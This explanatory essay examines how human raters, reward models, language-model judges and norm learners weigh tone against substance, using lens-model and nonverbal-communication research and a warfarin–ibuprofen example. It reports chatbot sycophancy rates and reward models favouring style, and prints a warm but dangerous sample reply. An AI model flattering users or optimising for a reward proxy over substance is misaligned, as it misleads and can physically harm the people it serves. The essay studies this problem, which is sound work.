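# How preference learners weight tone against substance when the two conflict

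## What tone, substance and preference learners are

A preference learner is any person or system that learns to tell better from worse from judgments, such as someone's choice between two replies, or the frowns a newcomer sees others get for what they do. Tone is the manner of a message or act, such as warm, curt, polite, rude or confident. Substance is what a message claims or recommends, or what an act does, judged by whether it is true, useful or harmful. Most of the time nobody needs to know which of the two earned approval, but it matters when they conflict. Psychologists have long studied what people do in such cases, and developers of AI systems now face the same problem because language models learn much of their behaviour from judgments of better and worse.

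A patient with a bad back who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. Reply A reads, "I'm so sorry, that sounds miserable. Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, so take some and be kind to yourself tonight." Reply B reads, "No. That combination can make you bleed. Ask a pharmacist."

Reply A is pleasant but dangerous. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, the NHS tells patients not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed to it, and to check any new medicine with a doctor or pharmacist first. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* explains that non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which include ibuprofen, can hinder platelet clumping, damage the stomach lining and make the body more sensitive to warfarin. According to *Shared Decision-Making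 for Drug-Drug Interactions*, almost half of patients on warfarin have some ongoing pain, and American shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, so patients are likely to ask this question.

The best guide to the size of the danger is *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), which followed 51,794 Danish patients on several types of anticoagulant. They had 3.5 bleeding episodes per 100 person-years while off NSAIDs and 6.3 while on them. For ibuprofen alone, the adjusted rate was 1.79 times the rate without any NSAID. Across all NSAIDs, the difference is roughly one extra bleed for every 36 patients who take one for a year. So most patients who follow reply A for a few days will come to no harm, and may well give it a good rating afterwards. They can't reliably learn from experience alone that the advice was bad.

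### The four combinations

Good or bad tone can go with good or bad substance, which gives four possible replies.

| | Good substance | Bad substance |
|---|---|---|
| **Good tone** | "I'm sorry you're in pain. Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin, because it can make you bleed. A pharmacist can suggest something safer." | Reply A |
| **Bad tone** | Reply B | "Ibuprofen's fine. Take it." |

Suppose a judge values each reply at *aT* + *bS*, where *T* is how good the tone is, *S* is how good the substance is, and *a* and *b* are the non-negative weights the judge puts on them. A warm, correct reply beats a curt, harmful one on both counts, so every judge who puts some weight on either will choose it. Even a thousand such choices would not show whether a judge cares only about substance or only about tone.

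Replies A and B form a conflict pair when one is better in tone and the other in substance. If A leads by Δ*T* in tone and trails by Δ*S* in substance, the judge picks A exactly when *a*Δ*T* is greater than *b*Δ*S*, so the choice depends on *a* and *b*, the judge's weights on tone and substance. The ratio *a*/*b* is the trade-off rate, the amount of substance the judge gives up for one unit of better tone.

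Pairs that differ in only one respect are also useful, but for a narrower question. Comparing two equally warm replies, one safe and one harmful, shows whether substance counts at all. If the judge gives numerical scores, an experimenter could estimate the weights *a* and *b* separately from such pairs and use them to predict the result of a conflict. But that prediction assumes that the weights don't change when tone and substance conflict, and they may. A judge who notices the dangerous advice might stop giving any credit for the kind words around it. This discounting would show up only in the mixed replies.

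A single conflict pair also doesn't show how a judge weighs tone against substance in general. A judge who picks reply B has shown only that the other reply's warmth did not outweigh its risk of bleeding. The same judge might prefer a warm reply with a small mistake to a curt one with none. Measuring a trade-off rate requires a series of pairs in which the size of the error varies.

Mixed replies do occur in practice. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots on a similar grid. One axis is sycophancy, which covers unearned flattery and giving way to a user without good reason, and the other is whether the chatbot properly acknowledges what the user has shared. Under an ordinary prompt, eight models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios written to test it. Seven of the eight failed on acknowledgement in 5.5% or fewer of the scenarios written to test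 that. The simulated users had a plan for applying pressure, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday chats, but in these tests most of the models erred towards reply A far more often than towards reply B.

### The four preference learners

A **human rater** reads a question, two replies and the instructions of whoever ordered the work, then chooses between the replies, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers most commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. That discards the strength of each preference, which matters for tone because a rater who mildly enjoys the warmth of reply A then cancels out one who is horrified by the bleeding risk. The choices are also judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the time pressure and cultural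 context in which raters work, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

A **reward model** takes a question and a single reply and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the reply into a score. This score combines the effects of warmth and accuracy, so you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

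A **language-model judge** is a general language model prompted to grade or compare replies. It takes in written instructions, the question and usually both replies, and outputs a verdict, often with a short explanation. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the length of the replies, their order and the names of the assistants. The prompt doesn't mention tone, so how much an apology should count is left to what the model learned in training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses "preference model" for both machine roles and distinguishes them by whether they score one reply or choose between two.

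A **norm learner** infers what a community permits or expects from what other people say, approve of and do, and usually acts accordingly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new member of staff at a care home, who has to learn where to walk, when anyone may change the television channel and how residents queue for snacks, though hardly any of this is written down. In the paper's simulation, a newcomer spends 200 steps in a place such as a café or a clothes shop, where a red X marks anyone who breaks a hidden rule, and keeps a written guess at the rule. The researchers then test whether the newcomer can finish its errands without breaking the rule, which the best language model did in 55.3% of test episodes.

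A rater treats curtness as a feature of the reply being judged, while a norm learner may treat it as evidence that someone has broken a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that real communities seldom sanction people with explicit marks such as red crosses, and instead use silence, avoidance and looks of disapproval.

A trainee at a pharmacy counter sees colleagues greet patients warmly and refer every question about ibuprofen and warfarin to the pharmacist. The trainee has to work out whether the pharmacy requires the greeting, the referral or both. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) treats this as inferring whether an act comes from a shared norm or a personal desire. Watching several people helps to tell the two apart, because norms are shared. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule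 Induction* (2024) makes the calculation manageable by having each learner assume that everyone else already knows and follows the norms. Under that assumption, one friendly colleague who tells patients to go ahead with the ibuprofen is evidence that the pharmacy allows this advice. Wynn and colleagues found that language models copied a group's irrelevant habits along with the rule that the group enforced.

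### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns raters' choices into the behaviour of a chatbot. A rater reads two replies to the same question and picks one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model *r* to them, so that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the difference between two replies' scores to estimate how often each will win. If reply A scores 1.0 and reply B scores 1.4, the difference is −0.4 and the model predicts that A will win about 40% of the time. Adding ten to both scores does not change the prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A high score therefore means that a reply should beat others with lower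 scores, not that it is safe or true.

Fitting minimizes the total penalty across all pairs. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far above the rejected one and grows as the rejected reply's score approaches and then exceeds the chosen one's. If 70 out of 100 raters choose the warm reply about ibuprofen (A) over the other reply (B), the total penalty is smallest when sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) equals 0.7, which means A scores about 0.85 higher than B. The reward model has then accurately reproduced its raters' preferences, and the harmful reply scores higher. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative the rater saw.

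The formula also connects choices to weights. If the score is *aT* + *bS*, the log odds that A wins equal *a*Δ*T* − *b*Δ*S*. We can therefore learn something about how strongly raters trade substance for tone, as well as which they favor, from the share who pick the warm reply across conflict pairs with errors of different sizes.

Developers then train another model, the chatbot itself, to write replies that earn a high *r*. The reward model scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the score is at best a stand-in for what people want, a penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps anybody, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour some stylistic features more than people do.

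### Where tone and substance run together

Tone and substance are easier to separate in replies A and B than in real replies, partly because A and B are invented. Lambert illustrates a difference in style with a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. But the warm reply also advises the person to choose the one or two points the audience should remember, which the blunt reply does not. A rater who prefers the warm reply may be responding to its kindness or to its better plan. The example supports Lambert's remark elsewhere that style "is intertwined with what the information is".

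Confidence is hard to classify as tone or substance. A speaker can state the same recommendation firmly or hesitantly, which is a matter of manner, but the choice also tells the listener how likely the speaker is to be right. When speakers are more confident about things they know, a listener has good reason to use that information. How good a reason depends on the cue's validity, meaning how strongly it is linked to the truth. "Never take ibuprofen with warfarin" would go slightly too far, because a doctor may sometimes allow it, but "some people prefer to avoid it" would be dangerously weak. Pulipaka and colleagues have a rule that confidence must match the strength of the evidence, and they put it on the substance side of their grid.

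Acknowledging distress can also be part of good advice. Pulipaka and colleagues say that it differs from giving in, and they count a reply as a failure if it has its facts right but coldly ignores what the user has shared. Their judge checks whether a reply would still address the person who shared the trouble if the warm words were removed. Reply A does badly on this test because, without the sympathy, "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin" could have gone to anyone. Reply B ignores the pain, which is a gap in its substance as much as in its tone. The NHS says that paracetamol is safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, and that a patient who still hurts after three or four days should speak to a pharmacist or doctor. A reply that took the bad back seriously would include this advice, even if its tone were brusque.

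Some users ask for harshness, and encouraging someone gently when they want a brutal critique of their essay doesn't follow their request. The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, so the judge would credit the harsh reply partly for substance. The same applies to other matters of form. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", and a lovely poem that ignores the letter fails the task. "Good tone" in the table above therefore means good for a patient in pain who did not ask for bluntness.

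Experimenters try to separate tone from substance by holding the content constant. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result again to correct for changes that come with any rewriting. Content can still slip in. In one of their examples, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a claim about jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day when it is made wordier. A workable rule is that if the new wording should change what a sensible reader believes or does, part of the change is substance, even if it looks like style.

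### Preference, intention and correctness

People arguing about tone tend to confuse three questions: which reply a judge prefers, what the judge thinks the speaker intends, and which judgment is correct. The answers can differ completely.

Comparison data, and the reward models that developers fit to them, capture only which reply people prefer. If a patient prefers reply A, a count of choices will record that accurately. The same patient may think the writer of reply B was impatient or didn't care, and still ring the pharmacist. Another may decide that the writer of A meant well but knew nothing about warfarin. Beliefs about motive can influence the choice, but a researcher has to ask about them because the choice alone doesn't reveal them.

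Correctness has to be measured against a standard independent of the judge. For the claim about ibuprofen, that standard is the medical guidance and the bleeding rates, which don't change with how many raters like the apology. It is harder to determine whether a judge was right to prefer one whole reply to another, because that also depends on how much tone should count. Few people would hesitate to choose a brusque reply over one that risks internal bleeding. But medical guidelines can't settle whether a warm reply with a small error is better than a curt one that gets everything right.

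## How to tell whether a judge gives a cue the weight it deserves

A judge can be right to let tone count. If people who write warm replies on a medical forum also tend to check their facts, warmth is a reasonable clue to good advice. Whether a judge gives tone too much weight depends on how closely tone tracks the quality being judged and how closely the judge's verdicts track tone. Psychologists compare these two relationships using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952 and others later applied to doctors, teachers and loan officers.

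### The lens model

Brunswik started from the idea that people usually can't observe what they want to know, and have to infer it from signs that are more or less reliable. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates this with a 1974 study by Einhorn, in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides.

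The hidden quality, or criterion, was how many months each patient went on to live. The cues were nine features of the slides. A cue's validity is its correlation with the criterion, and its utilization is its correlation with the judge's verdicts. A feature that looks ominous to pathologists but is unrelated to survival would have high utilization and no validity. Achievement is the correlation between the verdicts and the criterion across all the cases. It would be 1 if the verdicts tracked survival perfectly, and for these pathologists it was zero.

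The name comes from an analogy in which the hidden quality produces many cues and the judge combines them into one verdict, as a lens gathers rays of light. For the two replies about ibuprofen and warfarin, the criterion could be how likely the reply is to harm a patient who follows it. The cues would include the reply's claims, its warmth, its length and the firmness of its advice.

An achievement of zero could mean that the slides held no information about survival, or that they did but the pathologists relied on the wrong features or used the right ones inconsistently.

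### The equation

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain how researchers separate these possibilities, using an equation that Tucker published in 1964. The researcher needs many cases, with the cues, the judge's verdict and the true value for each. One regression predicts the truth from the cues, and another predicts the verdicts from the same cues. Then

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

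- *r_a* is achievement.
- *R_e* is the predictability of the task: the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It limits what anyone can achieve by adding up these cues.
- *R_s* is the judge's consistency: the correlation between the verdicts and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It falls when the judge treats similar cases differently.
- *G* is matching: the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the truth does.
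- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero when, for example, the judge picks up something valid that the researcher forgot to measure.

The equation holds because each regression splits a score into a part that the cues predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue. Verdicts and truth can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their remainders. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of *R_e* and *R_s*, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − *R_e*²) and √(1 − *R_s*²). One term of the equation is the product of the predicted parts' standard deviations and their correlation, *G*. The other is the same product for the remainders, whose correlation is *C*.

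Whether a judge gives tone the right weight is mostly a question about *G*. An erratic judge with the right weights may have the same achievement as a judge who gives kind words too much weight.

### One judge, three sets of replies

Suppose a researcher scores a large number of replies for tone, *T*, and substance, *S*, and standardises both scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *S* covers what a checker can see on the page, such as how many claims agree with medical guidance, so it is a good but imperfect guide to the quality of the advice. Quality depends on substance alone, but the judge weights tone and substance equally, scoring each reply at *T* + *S* plus random error. Let *R_e* be .8, *R_s* be .9 and *C* be 0.

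*G* is then the correlation between *S* and *T* + *S*. If *T* and *S* correlate at ρ, *G* is (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ), which simplifies to √((1 + ρ)/2). Achievement is *G* × .8 × .9.

| Correlation of tone and substance | *G* | Achievement | Share of random pairs that are conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .87 | .62 | one third |
| 0 | .71 | .51 | one half |
| −.5 | .50 | .36 | two thirds |

The judge follows the same rule in every row, but it looks sound where tone and substance tend to agree and poor where they tend to conflict.

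The last column, which assumes normally distributed scores, shows why. Random error aside, this judge always picks the reply with better substance when one reply leads on both counts, and does so half the time when the replies form a conflict pair. It therefore picks the better substance in 83% of all pairs in the top row, 75% in the middle row and 67% in the bottom row. The top row's figure is higher only because that set contains fewer conflict pairs.

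A judge who gives tone twice the weight of substance has an achievement of .54 in the set where the cues agree and zero in the set where they correlate at −.5. A judge who gives tone only a third of the weight of substance scores .70 and .68. The gap between the two judges is therefore .16 in the first set and .68 in the second, so a test made of ordinary replies, in which tone and substance mostly agree, would hide most of it.

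Holding *R_s* at .9 slightly overstates the judge's achievement. When tone and substance conflict, their sum varies less from reply to reply, so the same amount of random error has a larger effect. If the size of the error were fixed instead, the equal-weights judge's achievement would range from .64 down to .33.

### How well people match their weights to the truth

The published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers and about five decades of research. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, give its averages as .56 for achievement, .80 for *R_e*, .81 for *R_s* and .80 for *G*, which means people are fairly good at these tasks. But the equal-weights judge in the example beats that average achievement in the friendliest set of replies, so a judge can score well overall and still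 seriously overweight tone.

The 2007 working paper, which has a slightly different sample of 259 tasks, shows when people weight cues badly. Average achievement was .51 in tasks where one cue mattered more than all the lesser ones combined, and .66 in tasks where every cue deserved the same weight. Matching was also worse in the lopsided tasks, at .80 against .91. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people may start with a simplified picture of the task, which happens to fit when the cues deserve equal weight. If so, the judge who scores replies at *T* + *S* is plausible. The evidence is indirect, though, since most of the studies were laboratory exercises with only two or three cues, which are very different from reading a reply about a bad back.

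Telling people how the cues relate to the criterion improved their performance, but telling them how each case turned out did not, once the analysis accounted for their initial performance and for differences between tasks. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin and doesn't bleed learns only how one case turned out.

Researchers can also remove a judge's inconsistency without changing the weights. They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts and use it in the judge's place, which they call bootstrapping. Across the tasks in the working paper, the estimated average achievement of these formulas was .64, compared with .55 for the judges. A reward model is a much more elaborate formula fitted to raters' verdicts, so one would expect a similar benefit from smoothing out their lapses. But in the example, perfect consistency raises achievement only from .36 to .40 where tone and substance conflict,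 because the formula still applies the misplaced weight on tone.

Kaufmann and colleagues argued that earlier averages were too low because they weren't corrected for measurement error. If a pupil's reading score would change on a retest, even a teacher with perfect insight couldn't make judgments that correlate perfectly with it. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square roots of the measure's reliability and the judge's reliability. Kaufmann and colleagues applied corrections like this to 31 studies containing 49 tasks and 1,055 participants.

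| Average | Achievement | *G* | *R_s* | *R_e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | .39 | .63 | .77 | .73 |
| After correction | .45 | .77 | .85 | .81 |

Both achievement figures are below the .56 in *Determinants of linear judgment*, probably because Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which people got feedback or could learn during the task. The working paper is consistent with this explanation, since its average was .44 where people had no chance to learn and .60 where they did.

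The corrections rest partly on assumptions. Where a field had no retest data for its judges, Kaufmann and colleagues assumed a reliability of .90, and they treated objective outcomes as free of error. A corrected figure also describes how the judge would do if measurement were perfect, but the ratings a developer buys include the noise. The averages also combine very different results. Forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature correlated .96 with the actual temperature, while average achievement across the psychological tasks, several of which involved predicting violence, was .22.

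### Lie detection

People who try to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Psychologists had two explanations, that people rely on the wrong signs or that liars give few signs to rely on. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) extends the lens model to a language model's internal states and draws the same distinction between a lack of valid cues and a failure to use them properly. Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations against each other in a series of meta-analyses covering decades of experiments.

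They first examined which cues make people suspicious, using 66 cues from 153 samples of speakers. For most of those cues, they could also check whether the cue is actually associated with lying. In the selection below, a minus sign means the cue is associated with being honest or with seeming honest.

| Cue | Correlation with seeming to lie | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
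| Account seems inconsistent or ambivalent | .49 | .19 |
| Account is plausible | −.47 | −.11 |
| Speaker has a pleasant face | −.44 | −.05 |
| Speaker is cooperative | −.41 | −.32 |
| Account is detailed | −.37 | −.20 |
| Speaker makes eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

When a survey asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, averted eyes were the most common answer in 51 of the countries. Yet eye contact was less closely related to their actual verdicts than most other cues were. The weight a judge gives tone is therefore better estimated from the judge's verdicts than from the judge's own account.

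Across the 57 cues with data on both lying and seeming to lie, the average correlation, ignoring signs, was .09 with lying (validity) and .25 with seeming to lie (utilization). That gap alone doesn't show that judges misuse the cues. If lying barely shows in behaviour, almost any consistent way of judging will produce utilizations larger than the validities. *G* depends on whether the two are proportional, and they roughly were, since cues with more validity also tended to get more use (*r* = .59). In 25 samples where researchers had measured both on the same speakers, the corresponding figure was .72.

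Hartwig and Bond then put the whole equation together. Combinations of cues predicted actual lying with an *R_e* of .36 and predicted people's verdicts with an *R_s* of .63. Achievement was already known to be about .21. Taking *C* as zero, they solved for the missing term:

*G* = .21/(.36 × .63) = .93.

Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail to detect lies mainly because the cues are weak. The .93 estimate of *G* is shaky because it comes from dividing averages from different sets of studies, and nobody had reported *C* for lie detection. If *C* lies between .02 and .06, as in other lens studies, they calculate that *G* falls to between .73 and .86, which is unremarkable. Their main conclusion still holds, because even with perfect matching and *C* at zero, achievement would rise only from .21 to .23. If lies were as predictable as the average criterion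 in *Determinants of linear judgment*, with *R_e* at .80, achievement would be about .47 with no change in the judges.

Overall *G* can be high even when people badly overweight one cue, and a pleasant face may be such a cue. People trusted it about as much as a plausible account, though it was almost unrelated to honesty. The mismatch was even greater for seeming competent. After Hartwig and Bond scaled down all the utilizations because they were generally larger than the validities, the utilization of only one cue, arm movements, still differed significantly from its validity. But the figure for competence and actual lying comes from just 90 speakers, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. This meta-analysis therefore does not prove that people give an agreeable manner the weight it deserves.

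If weak cues are the problem, training the judge is the wrong remedy, and courses on spotting liars have produced little or no improvement. Hartwig and Bond recommend making lies easier to detect. In one experiment, liars stole a wallet from a briefcase that truth tellers had only touched. When interviewers said at the start that they had found fingerprints, both groups offered plausible explanations. When interviewers withheld this and asked about the briefcase first, liars often denied having been near it.

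The same reasoning applies to raters of AI replies. A rater who has never heard of warfarin sees one writer say that ibuprofen is fine and another say that it isn't, and has little except tone to go on. Putting the NHS guidance next to the replies would help, while telling the rater to ignore the warmth would do little.

### Where the method can mislead

The equation assumes that judges add up cues, which they may not do. Suppose a judge gives a warm, correct reply 2 points, a curt, correct one 1 point, and any harmful reply 0, whether warm or curt. This judge ignores warmth when the advice is harmful. A linear formula fitted to those four scores still correlates .95 with them, even though it predicts that the warm, harmful reply will score half a point more than the curt, harmful one. So a high *R_s* is poor evidence that a judge is trading tone against substance at a fixed rate. *C* can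 capture some of what the linear formula misses, and it averaged .17 in the working paper's tasks with expert judges and .03 in those with novices. But *C* also rises when researchers leave out a valid cue that the judge used, and a high *C* alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

Correlated cues make a judge's weights harder to estimate. If tone and substance correlate at .9, the standard errors of their estimated weights are about 2.3 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated cues, because the two cues differ in so few cases. *G* also loses its meaning, since a judge who looked only at tone would have a *G* of .9. People can also switch between correlated cues from case to case, as Brunswik expected, and a single set of weights averages over the switching. In the working paper, 62% of the laboratory studies avoided these problems by using uncorrelated cues, but none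 of the field studies did, which makes it hard to apply the laboratory averages to real replies.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use a measure that depends less on the mix of cases. They estimate the weights behind a language model's decisions and behind an organisation's past decisions, then take the cosine between the two lists of weights. For the judge who scores replies at *T* + *S*, the cosine with the correct weights is .71 whatever the correlation between the cues. The cosine describes the judge's rule and *G* describes how well that rule does on a particular set of replies, so it makes sense to report both. Neither is useful if the cues are so highly correlated that the weights can't be estimated reliably.

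A correlation also treats errors of the same size alike. Scoring a dangerous reply two points too high lowers achievement as much as scoring a safe reply two points too low, although only the first error could seriously injure someone.

The hardest requirement to meet is an independent measure of the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies that had none, so their averages describe only tasks where somebody could look up the answer. Some of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues included used another person's opinion as the criterion, such as a single physician's view of how severe a patient's heart failure was. In those studies, achievement measures only how well the judge agrees with that person. If a developer checks one rater against another and both favor replies that sound sympathetic, their shared preference for tone will count as accuracy.

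Weller and Barkett encountered a version of this with a set of historical German credit decisions. Five language models classified applicants as good or bad risks, and their accuracy on a balanced sample was between 44% and 54%, close to chance. The models had similar accuracy but very different policies, with one approving 5.5% of applicants and another 68%. Adjusting their weights to match the bank's might reproduce past discrimination, because the bank's decisions gave some weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers.

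Unlike a reply's medical claims, its overall quality can't be checked against a known answer. A researcher can still use the lens model by choosing a narrower criterion, such as whether the advice is safe, and asking raters to judge that. But if raters are asked which reply is better overall, a low *G* against safety may mean only that they also valued the sympathy.

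## How listeners judge words and tone of voice that contradict each other

Psychologists who study contradictory messages create the conflict themselves, whereas lens-model researchers mostly study whatever cues a set of cases contains. For example, a psychologist might have someone say kind words in a cold voice and ask listeners what the speaker feels. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 1967. They gave rise to the popular claim that 93% of communication is non-verbal, but they do not support it.

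### Nine words in three tones

Albert Mehrabian and Morton Wiener used preliminary ratings to choose three positive words ("honey", "thanks", "dear"), three neutral ones ("maybe", "really", "oh") and three negative ones ("don't", "brute", "terrible"). Two women recorded each word in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone. According to *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, listeners heard every combination and rated the speaker's attitude towards an imaginary person. A third of the listeners were told to go by the meaning of the word, a third by the tone, and a third by everything they heard.

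Listeners asked to attend to the words relied mainly on them. Those asked to attend to tone or to use everything relied mainly on tone, though the words still had some influence on the group attending to tone. So people can change the weight they give a cue when asked, but they can't always ignore the other. Bentz (1973), in *Do actions speak louder than words?*, points out that the effect of tone differed between the two speakers. With only two voices, it is hard to say how large the effect would be for a typical speaker.

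In the experiment, the word and the tone of voice were both signs of whether the speaker liked the other person. "Honey" makes no claim and gives no advice, so in a written reply about ibuprofen it would be part of the tone. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh two signs of a speaker's feelings, not how they weigh kindness against a risk of bleeding.

### How the 7-38-55 figures came about

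Mehrabian and Susan Ferris then paired recordings of a single word, "maybe", spoken in three tones of voice, with photographs of positive, neutral and negative facial expressions. Bentz reports that the face accounted for 41.1% of the variance in listeners' ratings and the voice for 19.3%. The word could not account for any of the variance because it was the same in every recording.

The last paragraph of their paper combined the two studies, describing the total effect as a weighted sum of words (.07), voice (.38) and face (.55). But as Lapakko (2007) points out in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, neither study compared all three channels. The study with photographs had just 37 participants, all female psychology students.

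*How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?* calls the origin of the weights unclear, but arithmetic suggests a likely one. When an experiment uses every combination of cues equally often, the variance a cue explains is proportional to the square of its effect. The ratio of the face's effect to the voice's was therefore about √(41.1/19.3), or 1.46, which is almost exactly the ratio of their weights, .55/.38. The weights also make the voice 5.4 times as influential as the words, a ratio that could only have come from the nine-word study. Combining the two ratios assumes that a voice saying "maybe" beside a photograph has the same influence as a voice saying "brute" with no face in view.

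The formula also gives the face more weight than words and voice combined, so it wrongly predicts that a smile will outweigh unkind words in an unkind voice. *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception* (Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues, 1982) describes an experiment by Daphne Bugental and colleagues that included this combination. People rated a positive face with negative words and voice less favourably than a negative face with positive words and voice. The face had more influence than either words or voice alone, but less than the two combined when they agreed.

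In *Silent Messages*, Mehrabian restricts his equation to people who are talking about their feelings or attitudes. Bentz shows that he had broadened it somewhat in 1971, when he changed "total liking" to "total feeling" and predicted that the order of the three channels would still hold. But he never applied it to communication in general. In a letter to Lapakko, he called doing so absurd and gave the example of telling someone which desk drawer an eraser is in.

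Lapakko examined 79 websites that repeated the 7-38-55 figures. Seventy-five presented them as correct, 63 applied them to communication in general, and one misattributed them to "Dr. Moravian from Stanford University". Textbooks have repeated similar claims. In *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*, Dori-Hacohen (2024) traced a supposedly more cautious estimate, that 60% to 65% of meaning is non-verbal, through three generations of books to the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell, who had offered it as a guess "in pseudostatistics". Dori-Hacohen thinks Birdwhistell was joking. FEMA, the American emergency-management agency, now says in a training sheet, *Non-verbal Communication Statistics Wrong*, that the 7-38-55 figures are false.

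### Measuring each cue alone

If an experimenter pairs a mildly kind sentence with a furious face, viewers will probably give more weight to the face, but this may be only because the face was angrier than the sentence was kind. To address this problem, Argyle, Alkema and Gilmour (1971) first matched the strength of the words and the delivery in *The Communication of Friendly and Hostile Attitudes by Verbal and Non-verbal Signals*. They then combined friendly or hostile words with friendly or hostile delivery in acted videotapes, and asked viewers to rate the performer.

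Even with the cues matched, delivery explained 12.5 times as much of the variance in ratings as the words did, and moved the ratings 5.7 times as far. This is better evidence for the influence of delivery than anything in the 1967 studies. But it doesn't show how much of that influence came from the voice, because Argyle and colleagues did not separate the voice from what viewers could see, as Noller (1985) notes in *Video Primacy*.

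In their other experiment, the words were stronger, and the ratio of explained variance fell from 12.5 to 1 to 1.67 to 1. This could have happened without any change in how viewers weighted the words and the delivery. A cue's effect on a rating is its weight multiplied by how far the cue varies, so doubling the range of the words quadruples the variance they explain. The ratio fell by a factor of about 7.5, so making the words about 2.7 times stronger relative to the delivery (the square root of 7.5) could account for the whole change. This estimate is rough, since by the same rule a variance ratio of 12.5 implies a 3.5-fold difference in effect, but Argyle and colleagues measured 5.7.

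The weight listeners give to words or tone means little until researchers have measured the strength of each cue separately. For chatbot replies, this means measuring both how strong the sympathy is and how large the error is. Tests of models also need to match the two cues in strength.

Noller points out that the channels may not carry equal amounts of information in natural conversation, so results from matched cues don't show how often manner outweighs words in everyday talk.

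Viewers also rated the inconsistent performances as insincere, unstable and confusing. They evidently noticed the clash and drew conclusions about the performer, including about motive. A weighted sum of words and delivery can't explain these ratings, because a performer whose friendly words and hostile delivery cancelled out should have seemed neutral.

### The question changes the answer

Howard Friedman showed people photographs of four facial expressions, each paired in turn with four written sentences from a teacher to a student. The face had the most influence when he asked how friendly the teacher was being, but the words had the most influence when he asked what grade the teacher would probably give the student. The materials were the same for both questions, so how much weight people gave the face and the words depended on what they were asked to judge.

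Noller concludes from this and other studies that people rely more on words when the words contain more relevant information and when the task calls for reasoning about facts. In one study of truthfulness, for example, the best predictor of whether people believed a speaker was how plausible the statements were. Raters comparing the replies about ibuprofen may likewise focus on tone if asked which writer cares more, and on substance if asked which reply is safer to follow. If asked to choose the "better" reply, they have to decide which of those questions to answer.

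How much a channel counts also depends on its content. Friedman found that an angry face led to very negative ratings even with a positive sentence. Bugental found that when the words were strongly positive or negative, the negative part of a mixed message counted most, whether it was in the words or the voice. When the words were only moderately positive or negative, the positive part counted most. A single weight for tone would average over these opposite results.

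### Channels that are hard to control

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969 that some channels of expression are harder to control than others and so are more likely to reveal what a person wants to hide. They called such slips leakage. They argued that people control their faces better than their bodies, and later researchers extended the idea to the voice. Someone who dislikes a colleague can easily say "lovely to see you" but may find it harder to sound pleased. If tone is harder to control than words, it is a more valid cue to the speaker's feelings, and listeners are right to give it more weight.

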